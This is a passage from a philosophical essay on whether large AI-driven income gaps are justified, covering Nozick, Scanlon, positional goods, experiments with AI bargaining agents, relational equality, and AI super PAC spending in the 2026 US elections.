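Nozick anticipated arguments of this kind. He imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts over 138 days, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up a day for a scheme you never agreed to join. He also thought that a person who throws a book into your house may not then demand payment for it. He concluded that although we all benefit from the language and institutions that earlier people created, we do not owe a general debt that today's society can collect.

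Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale to make money from it, unlike someone who happens to overhear a broadcast. They also think that a company that joins a practice and profits greatly from it has a duty to make a fair contribution, even though it never asked for the knowledge that already existed when it was founded.

The reply answers the example of the thrown book, since a company that collects books for profit can't plausibly say it never wanted them. It is less successful on two other points. Nozick was attacking obligations that others may enforce, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a company might have a duty of fairness that nobody may enforce, so a tax would need further justification. Nozick also thought it especially clear that you need not repay people for benefits that somebody else provided. Leibniz is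 dead and cannot collect what AI companies owe him, and it takes some argument to show that a person living today can collect it instead.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also consider whether fishers, young children and people on remote islands really contribute to AI. One answer is that humanity owns the world's natural resources in common, so everyone is due something when companies use them. But as Nozick pointed out, defenders of collective property have to explain how it arises, just as defenders of private property do. A second, practical answer is that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best way to avoid leaving contributors out is to make sure everyone benefits. This supports a broad dividend, though it would pay some people who contributed nothing.

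### Scanlon on property and institutions

Scanlon accepts part of the Chamberlain argument. In passages that Mises Wire quotes, he agrees that a government cannot prevent the inequality by forbidding the payments, because money is of little use to people who may not spend it as they want. But he thinks the government may tax Chamberlain's gains, because how much of the money belongs to Chamberlain depends on a system of property and taxation. That system is justified only if its benefits are important enough that people cannot reasonably object to being excluded from what others own.

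On this view, entitlements are real but arise within institutions. If the law promised each of the ten people $400,000 and a minister seized the money for his friends, the ten would have a serious complaint. But they could not defend the law merely by pointing out that it makes the money theirs.

Mises Wire objects that people could reasonably reject only rules that leave them worse off than they would be outside society, and that Scanlon adds the demand for more equality himself. This seems to misread the test, which compares a principle with the available alternatives. One of the ninety may be far better off under Steep than alone in a wilderness and still ask why society did not choose Moderate. But the test leaves room for some libertarian concerns, because people have strong reasons to want control over what they have built, and the ten can include those reasons in their complaint.

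In his book, Scanlon also requires that large inequalities be either impossible to eliminate without infringing important personal liberties or necessary for the economy to work in a way that benefits everyone. On Mises Wire's reading, he objects whenever a society could reduce an inequality without infringing such liberties or making the less well off any worse off. Moving from Steep to Moderate would benefit the ninety, so Steep would then fail this test unless the required taxes infringed an important liberty. Nozick thought they would. Scanlon thinks a tax can leave people free to make exchanges as long as it does not take so much that the freedom becomes worthless.

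### What evidence could settle

A defensible measure of contribution would help resolve the dispute between Mulligan and the companies. Companies hold much of the relevant information, and Vincent (2026) proposes a way to get it from them. Governments would tax AI companies on the presumption that they profit from common data, but a company could avoid the tax by showing which data produced which capabilities.

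Evidence about how returns affect innovation would matter to more people. If AI companies would invest as much after a large tax increase, the incentive argument would no longer support their present profits, and a scheme more equal than Moderate might produce the same total. But even people who care only about the worst off would have a reason to leave the companies more if the tax would sharply reduce investment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat this as an open empirical question.

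Nozick would oppose taking a company's property even if evidence showed that the public had contributed most of the value and that the tax had no effect on innovation. Measuring people's contributions also would not show what society owes to a person who is too ill to contribute anything.

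## How one person's share changes what another's is worth

Everyone receives more money under Moderate and Steep than under Equal, and this is much of the case for unequal shares. The argument depends on $55,000 a year doing more for one of the ninety than $50,000 would, whatever the ten receive. The extra $5,000 probably does buy more food and medicine, because a society can produce more of both, but it may not help someone get a flat in the city centre if ten people with $1 million a year want to live there too.

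### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976, and the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift later gave it the meaning most philosophers now use. In *More on Positional Goods*, Brighouse (2004) describes them as goods whose worth to a person depends on where that person stands in the distribution. Education is the usual example. A bachelor's degree helps someone find a job, but it helps less if most other applicants have a master's.

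Growth cannot improve everyone's position in a good whose value to one person depends on how much others have. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, gives the example of votes. If some people have more votes than others and a government doubles everybody's, nobody gains power. Similarly, moving every runner's starting gate forward by the same distance does not change anyone's chance of winning. Most goods are only partly positional in this way. A degree, for example, can also give its holder knowledge that is worth having whatever other people know.

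One person's gain in a positional good need not equal another's loss. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen therefore prefers the term "win-lose" to "zero-sum" for competition over these goods. A rich family that builds a bigger house may gain only a little prestige but raise local prices enough to force a poorer family out of the neighbourhood.

According to *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025), Hirsch himself used the term differently, for scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as old master paintings, unspoilt land and leadership jobs. The two ideas are closely connected. If a fixed supply of land goes to whoever can pay most for it, how much land a person's income can buy depends on what everyone else earns.

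### A reason to narrow gaps without valuing equality

Brighouse and Swift use positional goods to answer the levelling-down objection. If a university stops awarding doctorates, people with master's degrees learn nothing more, but their degrees become more useful in the job market. Taking this kind of advantage away from people at the top therefore benefits someone else in at least one respect. Someone who holds the priority view has a reason to take it away if the people who benefit are worse off. Someone who holds the sufficiency view also has a reason if having enough of the good depends on not falling too far behind.

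Brighouse and Swift do not conclude that a society should always remove such advantages. They acknowledge that unequal or unfair competition can leave the losers better off overall, for example by making the economy more productive. But they think fair competition is valuable in its own right, so the losers may still have a complaint about how the competition works.

That second reason is close to Scanlon's objection that inequality can deprive people of a real opportunity to take part in economic institutions. Suppose the ten can each afford $100,000 a year of AI tutoring for their children, and a university admits the 10 applicants with the best exam results. Even if the examiners mark every paper impartially, a child of one of the ninety may have no real chance of a place, and the family could reasonably object to a rule that lets money decide who is well prepared. Giving each of the ninety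 an extra $1,000 for tutoring would not meet the objection if the ten responded by spending more too.

The family can make this complaint without believing that equality is good in itself. Cass (2023) points out in *Positional Goods and Social Equality* that Scanlon also accepts that avoiding stigma can be a reason to remove benefits from the better off, even when nobody can transfer them to the worst off.

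### Dividing a fixed stock

To see how much this matters under the three schemes, suppose people share a fixed stock of something everyone wants, such as land in one city, in proportion to their incomes. Each of the ninety gets 1.00% of the stock under Equal, 0.71% under Moderate and 0.37% under Steep. Each of the ten gets 1.00%, 3.57% and 6.69% respectively.

We also need to know how much people care about the stock compared with everything else they buy. Let *y* be a person's income, *s* their share of the stock and *a* a weight between 0 and 1. Their well-being is then:

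(1 − *a*) log *y* + *a* log *s*

If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on the stock, the weight *a* can be interpreted as that fraction, and people get the stock in proportion to their incomes. Each person's share is then their income divided by total income, so the formula reduces to log *y* minus *a* times the logarithm of total income. A rise in other people's incomes therefore hurts a person by raising the price of the stock.

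Under Steep, each of the ninety has 1.1 times the income they have under Equal, but the total is 2.99 times as large. They are worse off than under Equal once *a* exceeds log 1.1 ÷ log 2.99, or about 9%. Under Moderate, their income is 1.6 times as large and the total is 2.24 times as large, so they are worse off only if *a* exceeds about 58%. The next table gives the income that would leave one of the ninety equally well off in a society where everyone else had $50,000.

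| Weight on the fixed stock (*a*) | Moderate | Steep |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $80,000 | $55,000 |
| 10% | $73,800 | $49,300 |
| 30% | $62,800 | $39,600 |
| 60% | $49,300 | $28,500 |

Steep makes everyone better off than Equal when we consider only income. But if people spend even a tenth of their income on things in fixed supply, Steep makes ninety of the 100 worse off than Equal, and moving from Steep to Equal would no longer be levelling down. Moderate is far more robust, because the ninety remain better off than under Equal unless the fixed stock accounts for more than 58% of what they care about. Above that share, someone who wanted to make the worst off as well off as possible would have to choose Equal.

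The ninety lose part of the stock because the ten's incomes have risen much faster than theirs, but the calculation does not show that inequality as such causes the harm. If society could divide the total under Moderate equally, each person would have $112,000 and 1.00% of the stock, and would be better off than under Equal at any weight below 100%.

The formula also leaves out some things that would reduce the loss. Builders can add floors to buildings, and a good school can sometimes open a second site. Nor does the formula account for who receives the money people pay for the stock. If the ninety already owned the land, the ten would have to buy it from them, and the ninety could spend the proceeds on something else.

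The calculation also does not show that equal incomes are the best remedy. Society could adopt Moderate and give everyone 1.00% of the stock regardless of income, for instance by allocating school places by lottery. This is a form of insulation, meaning rules that stop wealth from buying advantage in another sphere. Each of the ninety would then have $30,000 more than under Equal and the same share of the stock. The ten would still have higher incomes, but those incomes would buy less, which might weaken the incentive that the example assumes.

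On the logarithmic scale, Scanlon's comparison of complaints gave the ten the stronger complaint in the choice between Moderate and Steep. Adding the fixed stock reverses this only when *a* exceeds about 94%. The stock matters more for the claim that everyone benefits from an inequality. Defenders of Steep need that claim if they want to justify Steep to the ninety.

### Relative income

The same formula can describe people who mind having less than others. Average income in the example is the total divided by 100, so giving total income a weight of *a* is equivalent to giving average income that weight. If people's welfare depends on relative income to that extent, the thresholds are again about 9% for Steep and 58% for Moderate, even if nothing is in fixed supply.

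Freiman cites mixed evidence on whether people care about their relative income. He takes a 2008 paper by Stevenson and Wolfers to suggest that a person's standing in the national income distribution has little effect on life satisfaction, which would put *a* close to zero for comparisons with the whole country. But he also cites 2008 research by Brown and colleagues to support the view that people care about their rank in pay. He recalls that the basketball player Bill Russell insisted on a contract for $100,001 in 1965 because his rival Wilt Chamberlain was getting $100,000. In laboratory experiments, people rate the same income more highly when few of the other incomes they see are above it.

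These findings are compatible if people mostly compare themselves with colleagues and neighbours, as Freiman thinks. It would then matter a good deal whether the ten lived among the ninety or elsewhere. It would also matter whether people care about the size of a gap or only about rank. Each of the ninety ranks below the same ten people under both Moderate and Steep, so concern about rank gives them no reason to prefer either.

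Some of the harm from having less does not depend on anyone's feelings. Adam Smith observed that a day labourer in his time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cass suggests that a smartphone, a credit card and an address now play a similar role. He also mentions a case from Scanlon in which officials turned away a woman seeking welfare payments for her granddaughter, but apparently restored the payments after a neighbour in designer clothes intervened. Someone who cannot get officials to listen has a complaint even if they feel no envy, and under Scanlon's test it is a stronger complaint than dissatisfaction with a neighbour's salary.

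### When only rank matters

Land is easy to divide, so a person with a slightly larger income can buy slightly more of it, but jobs are harder to divide. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If a government narrows the gaps in education but leaves everyone in the same order, the same three people get the jobs. If it makes everyone's education exactly equal, employers have to choose in some other way, and there are still only three jobs.

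Tyssedal concludes that Brighouse and Swift are wrong to claim that levelling down a positional good always benefits people who have less of it. Those people might do better under the new way of choosing, but he thinks this possibility is too slight to count as a benefit. Econlib similarly argues that the poorest would-be buyers of Picassos still cannot get one when their incomes rise, even if the gap between them and the richest buyers is shrinking.

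This objection works where only rank matters, but not where the size of the gap does. Moving from Steep to Moderate nearly doubles the share of land that each of the ninety can buy. If a school auctioned ten places to the highest bidders, the same move would not win the ninety any places, because the ten could outbid them under either scheme. The ninety would need equal incomes or a different admission rule, such as a lottery that gave each of the 100 a 10% chance. Tyssedal would presumably say, correctly, that the lottery benefits the ninety at the ten's expense without adding any places, but the ninety could still argue that it gives them a fairer opportunity.

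### Why education and wealth may be less positional than they look

Freiman distinguishes goods that are positional in principle from those that are positional only in practice. A good is not positional in principle if people with less of it could benefit from growth without moving up in the distribution. It may still be positional in practice if the benefits are too small or come too late.

To show that education is not positional in principle, Freiman imagines that Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's, to a job at a research institute. Donna then discovers a cure for cancer, receives new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Mary gains from Donna's education even though she is still less educated than Donna. Freiman compares jobs to apples. A rich buyer can outbid a poor one for today's apples, but farmers can grow more.

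Freiman also thinks growth will often help more than levelling down in practice. He cites an estimate that each additional year of schooling raises a country's growth rate by 0.58 percentage points. He calculates that if cutting a year of schooling reduced growth from 3% to 2.42%, a worker who started on $20,000 a year would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. This assumes that the worker's pay grows as fast as the economy. He calls his empirical case preliminary because a real comparison would depend on the policy and the period.

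Freiman makes a parallel argument about wealth and self-respect. People compete on different scales. A philosopher may care about publications, an athlete about records and someone else about a pub quiz. A richer society can support more of these pursuits, so more people can find something they are good at. If a government equalised wealth, people might start competing over something else. Another of his papers, *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, argues that capping what parents spend on schooling would be bad for poorer children, who benefit when rich parents spend on education.

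Advanced AI could weaken the argument about jobs. Donna's success helps Mary because Donna's institute needs to hire people. If AI agents could do the work for less, the institute might grow without hiring anyone. Mary could still gain from cheaper medicine or a public dividend, but her education would be no more useful for finding work than before. Education can therefore become more positional even while the economy grows quickly, if the number of desirable jobs stays the same or falls.

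### Civic status

Cass agrees with much of Freiman's criticism. He calls education and wealth "position-sensitive" because their value depends on relative position only under certain conditions, which a society can change. A society might increase the number of good jobs or persuade employers to ignore qualifications a job does not require. He notes that people in Sweden can reach high political office through experience in trade unions as well as through elite education. People who hold the priority or sufficiency views may prefer such measures to equal schooling.

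Cass is less convinced by Freiman's account of social inclusion. An athlete who wins at the Paralympics may gain a great deal of self-respect and still face stigma elsewhere, because belonging to one group does not ensure that people in general will take a person seriously. A society can limit how much unequal wealth affects the way people regard each other by restricting what money buys, so that the rich have more consumer goods but no better health care or schools. Cass doubts that this would always be enough, because people may still look down on anyone who has much less.

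He thinks Brighouse and Swift's argument works much better for a person's status as a citizen. He calls this good "position-defined" because having a certain status means standing above, below or level with others. A society cannot give everyone high status, since some citizens can rank higher only if others rank lower. The priority and sufficiency views therefore lead to the same conclusion as a demand for equality. Even Rawls's difference principle would require equal civic status.

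On Cass's account, equal status has three elements. People must have the goods that make them equal citizens, such as basic liberties and adequate education. They must receive these goods because they are equals and not out of pity, and everyone must know this. Other differences of rank can remain. For example, a boss may have more authority than an employee, as long as the boss's powers are limited and the employee has other options.

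This part of the argument is sound, but much of its strength comes from the definition. It does not show how large an income gap can be before people stop being equal citizens. Cass thinks basic liberties must be equal, but money and education probably need not be. People might therefore still be equal citizens under Moderate, depending on what the ten can do with $400,000 a year. If public offices began to deal with citizens mainly through AI agents, having a much worse agent could become a mark of low status, as lacking a linen shirt once was.

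### AI agents that bargain for people

AI may also be a positional good when people use it against one another. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in the agents' quality or number. Forethought expects that once AI surpasses humans, those who can spend the most on running it will have greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. The most direct experimental evidence so far concerns bargaining.

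Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate with each other over 50 products, including cars, electronics and real estate. The researchers gave both agents the retail price but only the seller the wholesale cost, and varied the buyer's budget. They compared pairs in which both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with pairs in which one side used a weaker model. In the 39 cases that every pairing completed, buyers with a weaker agent paid about 1–2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent received about 7–14% less.

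The size of the gap seems to have mattered. The weakest seller, GPT-3.5, lost about twice as much as Qwen2.5-14B when facing the same buyer. But some of the errors Zhu and colleagues found were due to incompetence. Another of the weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with about 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Giving everyone a competent agent would largely prevent that kind of loss, but a competent agent could still get a worse price against a better one.

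Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and possessions. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its AI model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents traded for them without human intervention in four parallel markets. The employees exchanged goods according to the results of one of these markets. In two markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

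Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so people with Haiku could not make up the difference by giving it tougher instructions.

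A higher price for the same item only transfers money from buyer to seller. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Better agents may have found worthwhile trades that others missed, which would benefit both parties, or they may have reached the same trades first. The four markets had 782 deals in total, an average of about 196, and the market that counted had 186 even though everyone in it had Opus. These totals are no evidence that better agents increased trade overall, but four markets are too few to settle the matter.

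People did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a few dollars did not matter much to them. But someone who loses money without noticing still has a complaint under Scanlon's test.

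*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. In its simulation of bargaining between firms, the stronger of two models from the same family took a larger share of the gains whether it was buying or selling. GPT-5.2, for example, profited against the smaller GPT-5-mini by being willing to hold out longer. Mixing stronger and weaker models did not significantly reduce the total gain, so the difference in ability mainly changed who got it. Between models from different companies, however, general capability did not by itself predict which would do better.

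Together, these experiments make it likely that a better agent gives its user some advantage at the other party's expense. They do not show that the rich will always have this advantage, because the best bargaining agent may be cheap. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, giving everyone a baseline service and certifying agents so that people can choose to deal only with agents of similar ability. Certification would not help a tenant who has to negotiate with whoever owns the flat. The paper also notes that agents could reduce other inequalities, particularly online platforms' power over their users.

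### What would show how positional AI gains are

The most useful experiment on bargaining would start with two weak agents, upgrade one, and then upgrade the other. If prices returned to their starting level and the parties made no additional worthwhile trades, the upgrades would have been purely positional. If both parties ended up better off than at the start, everyone could share part of the benefit. Researchers would need to repeat the test as models improve, since the advantage might disappear once both agents are good enough.

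For income, we would need to know how much people spend on things in fixed supply, and whether that supply is in fact fixed. Economists could study places where AI has made some residents much richer and see what happens to rents, school fees and the amount of housing. If builders responded quickly, *a* might be well below 9% and the ninety could benefit even from Steep. If rents absorbed most of their extra income, the ninety would have a strong reason to prefer Moderate or to ask for insulation. Economists could also study whether people in these places become less satisfied when their neighbours get richer, and whether the size of the gap matters.

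How much one person's share affects the value of another's probably depends on the AI gain. A drug that cures a disease helps a patient just as much when other patients also get the drug, although better health can also give someone an advantage in looking for work. Tutoring teaches children things worth knowing and also helps some of them get ahead of others. The value of an agent that only haggles over the price of a bicycle is almost purely positional, meaning that it depends on how one person's share compares with another's.

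## When large shares give control over other people

When the ten outbid the ninety for land or school places, they get more of what everyone wants but gain no say over what the ninety do. They would gain that say if they owned most of the companies that employ the ninety or run their hospitals. Defenders of relational equality see this kind of power as a central reason to object to very unequal shares.

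### Equality as a relation

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) attacked luck egalitarianism, arguing that many egalitarian philosophers had mistaken the goal. Arneson (1999), in a reply to her, describes luck egalitarianism's aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did nothing to bring on themselves. In the ideal luck egalitarian society, the only remaining inequalities come from people's own choices or faults.

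Anderson objected that this theory is too harsh on people who make bad choices. Under it, an uninsured driver who causes an accident might have no claim to an ambulance. She also thought the theory insults the people it helps, and she imagined a government sending out cheques with letters explaining that the recipients were untalented or ugly. Historical movements for equality fought slavery, caste and the subjection of women, and Anderson thought the point of equality is to end such oppression.

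In her own view, everyone should have what they need to function as an equal in work, politics and ordinary social life. This does not require equal incomes. How large an income gap she would accept depends partly on how well a society prevents people from turning money into status or influence over elections.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to be anyone's social inferior. One person can be another's inferior by having less power or authority, or by receiving less regard. But not every such difference creates an objectionable hierarchy. A manager's authority over an employee, for example, ends with the working day, and both have one vote at elections. A fortune has fewer of these limits than a manager's post, because it has no fixed term or job description and nobody can vote its owner out.

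Ingrid Robeyns argues for an upper limit on wealth, a view she calls limitarianism. Her reasons include that very rich people can turn money into political power and that their surplus could meet other people's urgent needs. In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, she suggests a political limit of roughly ten million pounds, euros or dollars per person, and an ethical limit of about one million that people should set for themselves. If the ten's whole income came from capital earning 5% a year, each would own $8 million under Moderate and $20 million under Steep. Her political limit would then rule out Steep but not Moderate.

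These views do not lead to exactly equal shares. *Distributions and Relations* accepts that good relations can survive some inequality if everyone has enough and the gap is not too large. But it says a large gap can spoil relations even if the rich dominate nobody. In its example, Betty buys groceries for Mike while he is at home with sick children, so he owes her a favour. If Betty were so rich that she would never need his help, Mike might prefer not to accept hers. This harm is modest compared with being under someone's control, and it seems too slight to justify a large loss of income.

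### A majority stake

Suppose voting shares in the example's AI companies follow income, so a person with 1% of total income has 1% of the votes. The ten then hold 10% of the votes under Equal, 36% under Moderate and 67% under Steep. The last column below assumes the ten always vote together while each of the ninety votes at random.

| Scheme | Votes held by the ten | Supporters they need among the ninety | Chance that the ten get their way |
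|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 10% | 41 | about 83% |
| Moderate | 36% | 21 | almost 100% |
| Steep | 67% | 0 | 100% |

Everyone has a higher income under Steep than under Equal, but the ninety no longer hold a majority of the votes. Even if they all agreed, they could not stop the companies from closing a hospital or moving every job abroad. Any eight of the ten could outvote everyone else.

Organisation matters as well as a majority. The ten would win practically every vote under Moderate too if the ninety were disorganised, but under Moderate the ninety could defeat them by organising. The table also shows that a disciplined group can have a great deal of influence even when holdings are equal.

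### Too few options, or someone else's will

One of Scanlon's two reasons for objecting to control is that people want valuable options and want to be well placed to choose among them. If a few people own almost all of a society's wealth, they may decide where and how others can work and what they can buy. Those who own the main media can also influence how people see themselves and their society.

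More money is a partial remedy for this first kind of complaint. One of the ninety can do more with $55,000 a year than with $50,000, and can also leave a bad job if many employers compete for workers. But the ninety would have the complaint again if the ten owned every employer. The complaint depends on how good each person's options are, so the ninety could have no such complaint even when the ten own a great deal.

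The second reason is that people object to being under the control of others. Scanlon takes this idea from the republican tradition, particularly from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person can dominate another without interfering. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it.

Even if the ten ran the companies under Steep for twenty years exactly as the ninety wished, and nobody lost a job or an option, the ninety would still depend on the ten's goodwill. A sensible person among them might avoid criticising the owners in public. Raising everyone's income to $80,000 would not remove this second complaint if the ten kept the same power.

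### Status and fair politics

Scanlon's objection from status applies when a society marks some people as inferior, for example by shutting them out of desirable occupations. This can happen even when no one denies their basic equal standing. He assumes that the class system of nineteenth-century Britain treated the lower classes only as unsuited to certain social and political roles, not as less than human.

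He does not think that the rise of the richest 1% creates objectionable differences in status, though the gap between the very poor and everyone else may do so. Under Steep, for example, 90% of people have $55,000, so that standard of living is normal and nobody need be ashamed of it. If instead 90% had $1 million and 10% had $55,000, the poorer group might be unable to dress, travel or entertain as their neighbours expected.

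Political unfairness is a separate objection from control, although the two overlap. The rich can influence public discussion, run for office and gain access to officeholders more easily than other people. Scanlon thinks this matters partly because it affects whether laws are legitimate. The poor have reason to want fair institutions even if fairness does not make them better off.

He also suspects that recent inequality is as much an effect of unfair politics as a cause of it. Financial firms, for instance, used their political influence to obtain deregulation, which raised incomes in finance. Pressure for lower taxes can also lead governments to cut schools and health care, and so fail in their obligations to some citizens. If he is right, a large gap can lead to policies that widen it.

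### Forbidding the gap or its use

A law against abusing power would answer much of the complaint about options. It could forbid the ten to sack workers for their opinions or to refuse customers without good cause. It would not fully answer the complaint about being under the ten's control, because they would still decide everything the law left open. A gap in income produces this power only if money buys votes in companies, influence over lawmakers, or something else on which other people depend.

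So equal standing seems to allow the gap itself but forbid the ability to turn it into control, even if no one uses that ability. Scanlon's test supports this. A fourth scheme could pay everyone the same as Steep but give each of the 100 people one vote in the AI companies. The ten would still have $1 million each, so they could complain only about losing control over others. That complaint is weak compared with the ninety's objection to being controlled, so the ninety could reasonably reject Steep in its original form.

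This argument works only if the fourth scheme is available. If investors would not build the companies without controlling them, the choice is again between Moderate and Steep, where the ten had the stronger complaint on the logarithmic scale. The ninety's objection to being controlled would reverse that result if, for each of them, living under the ten's control was worse than having their income cut from $55,000 to $32,000. Some people might find having no say over their work or their hospital that bad, while others would prefer the higher income.

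### Whether the objection is about equality

Christian Schemmel's essay on Scanlon's book, "The Many Evils of Inequality", raises the criticism that the control objection may not be about equality at all. A tyrant who lived as modestly as his subjects would still control them. If the ten control the ninety, the ninety could say that they object to being controlled, and that the difference in wealth only made this possible. A government might then meet the objection by giving everyone secure rights and enough options, without comparing people's power.

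This criticism seems correct about the first strand, since a person with too few options needs more of them, just as a hungry person needs food. Scanlon calls the second strand "more thoroughly egalitarian", because it objects to economic inequality and also rests on reasons to object to an unequal relation.

A person can be exposed to harm from someone else without being in that person's power. Suppose two farmers share a river, and each controls a gate that can cut off the other's water. Both are exposed to harm, and they may well want a safer arrangement, but neither is in the other's power. If one farmer controlled both gates, the other would be in that farmer's power. Giving the second farmer the gate to the neighbour's water would make the two equal in power, although the second farmer's own water would be no safer.

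Kolodny's account explains this well, since he objects to one person having more power over another than the other has in return. People who think the only problem in either valley is an insecure water supply will find the reply unconvincing. But even if the reply succeeds, it shows that people should have equal power, and equal money matters only as a means to that. Equal money is also not enough to secure equal power, since the tyrant's subjects had equal money and were still his inferiors.

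### Whose preferences policy follows

How much political power money brings is an empirical question. In the best-known American study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. If one in five affluent people supported a change, it had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with about 45% if four in five supported it. Once they took account of what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to adoption.

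Critics doubt that the rich win as often as this suggests. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that the rich and the middle agree more than 90% of the time, and that when they disagree, "the rich win only a little more often than the middle" (quoted in Washington Monthly, 2016).

A newer criticism concerns the statistics. In Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”*, the political scientist Peter Enns explains that earlier work by Gilens looked only at policies on which income groups disagreed. Enns argues that this made the government seem to ignore everyone but the affluent. The following invented figures show how that can happen, assuming that the chance of adopting a policy depends 60% on support among the rich and 40% on support among the poor.

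| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 54% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 46% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The poor have 40% of the influence, although comparing only B and C would suggest that a policy's chances fall when more of the poor support it. The rich still have more than their share, and Enns's own results are compatible with this, because proposals were more likely to become law when the affluent favoured them more than other people did. Enns doubts that this pattern amounts to a political advantage. Gelman thinks the broader claim that rich people have more influence still holds.

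Both agree that the surveys, which compare ordinary citizens with roughly the richest 10% or 20%, cannot measure the influence of people with hundreds of millions of dollars. This limitation matters more for AI. Enns agrees that people that rich probably have much more influence than someone at the 90th percentile.

Studies of other countries reach similar conclusions to the American ones. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2021) found that policy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden matched the preferences of affluent citizens much better than those of other citizens. WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* describes a systematic review of 25 studies, which found that responsiveness was on average as unequal in European countries as in the United States.

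Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, found a smaller difference when they compared countries. According to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*, they also tested whether economic inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or turnout explained why the rich do better in some countries than in others, and none of them did. This result gives no support to either limiting political money or reducing economic inequality as a remedy. But surveys that miss the very rich may also miss the effect of rules aimed at them.

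### AI money in the 2026 US elections

The US congressional elections of November 2026 provide more direct evidence about people with very large sums to spend. AI companies' executives and investors gave much of their money to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

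The two main networks disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending its gifts on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million.

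Each of the $25 million gifts is about 455 times the yearly income of one of the ninety under Steep. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while Public First and its allies spent between $15 million and $19 million supporting him, depending on which groups one counts.

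Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher told both sides, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores may not have given Leading the Future what it wanted.

The networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the outcomes of the competitive races, and the table shows how much AI money was spent in some of them.

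| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
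| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Stan puts the South Carolina figure at $4.8 million. White counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $74.7 million was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate election, so the total is weaker evidence about AI groups.

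These results are good evidence that AI money could not reliably choose winners in 2026, but weaker evidence about how many votes it moved. The groups decided where to spend, many of their candidates were Republicans, and the Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the money.

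Success rates can also overstate influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined a claim that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

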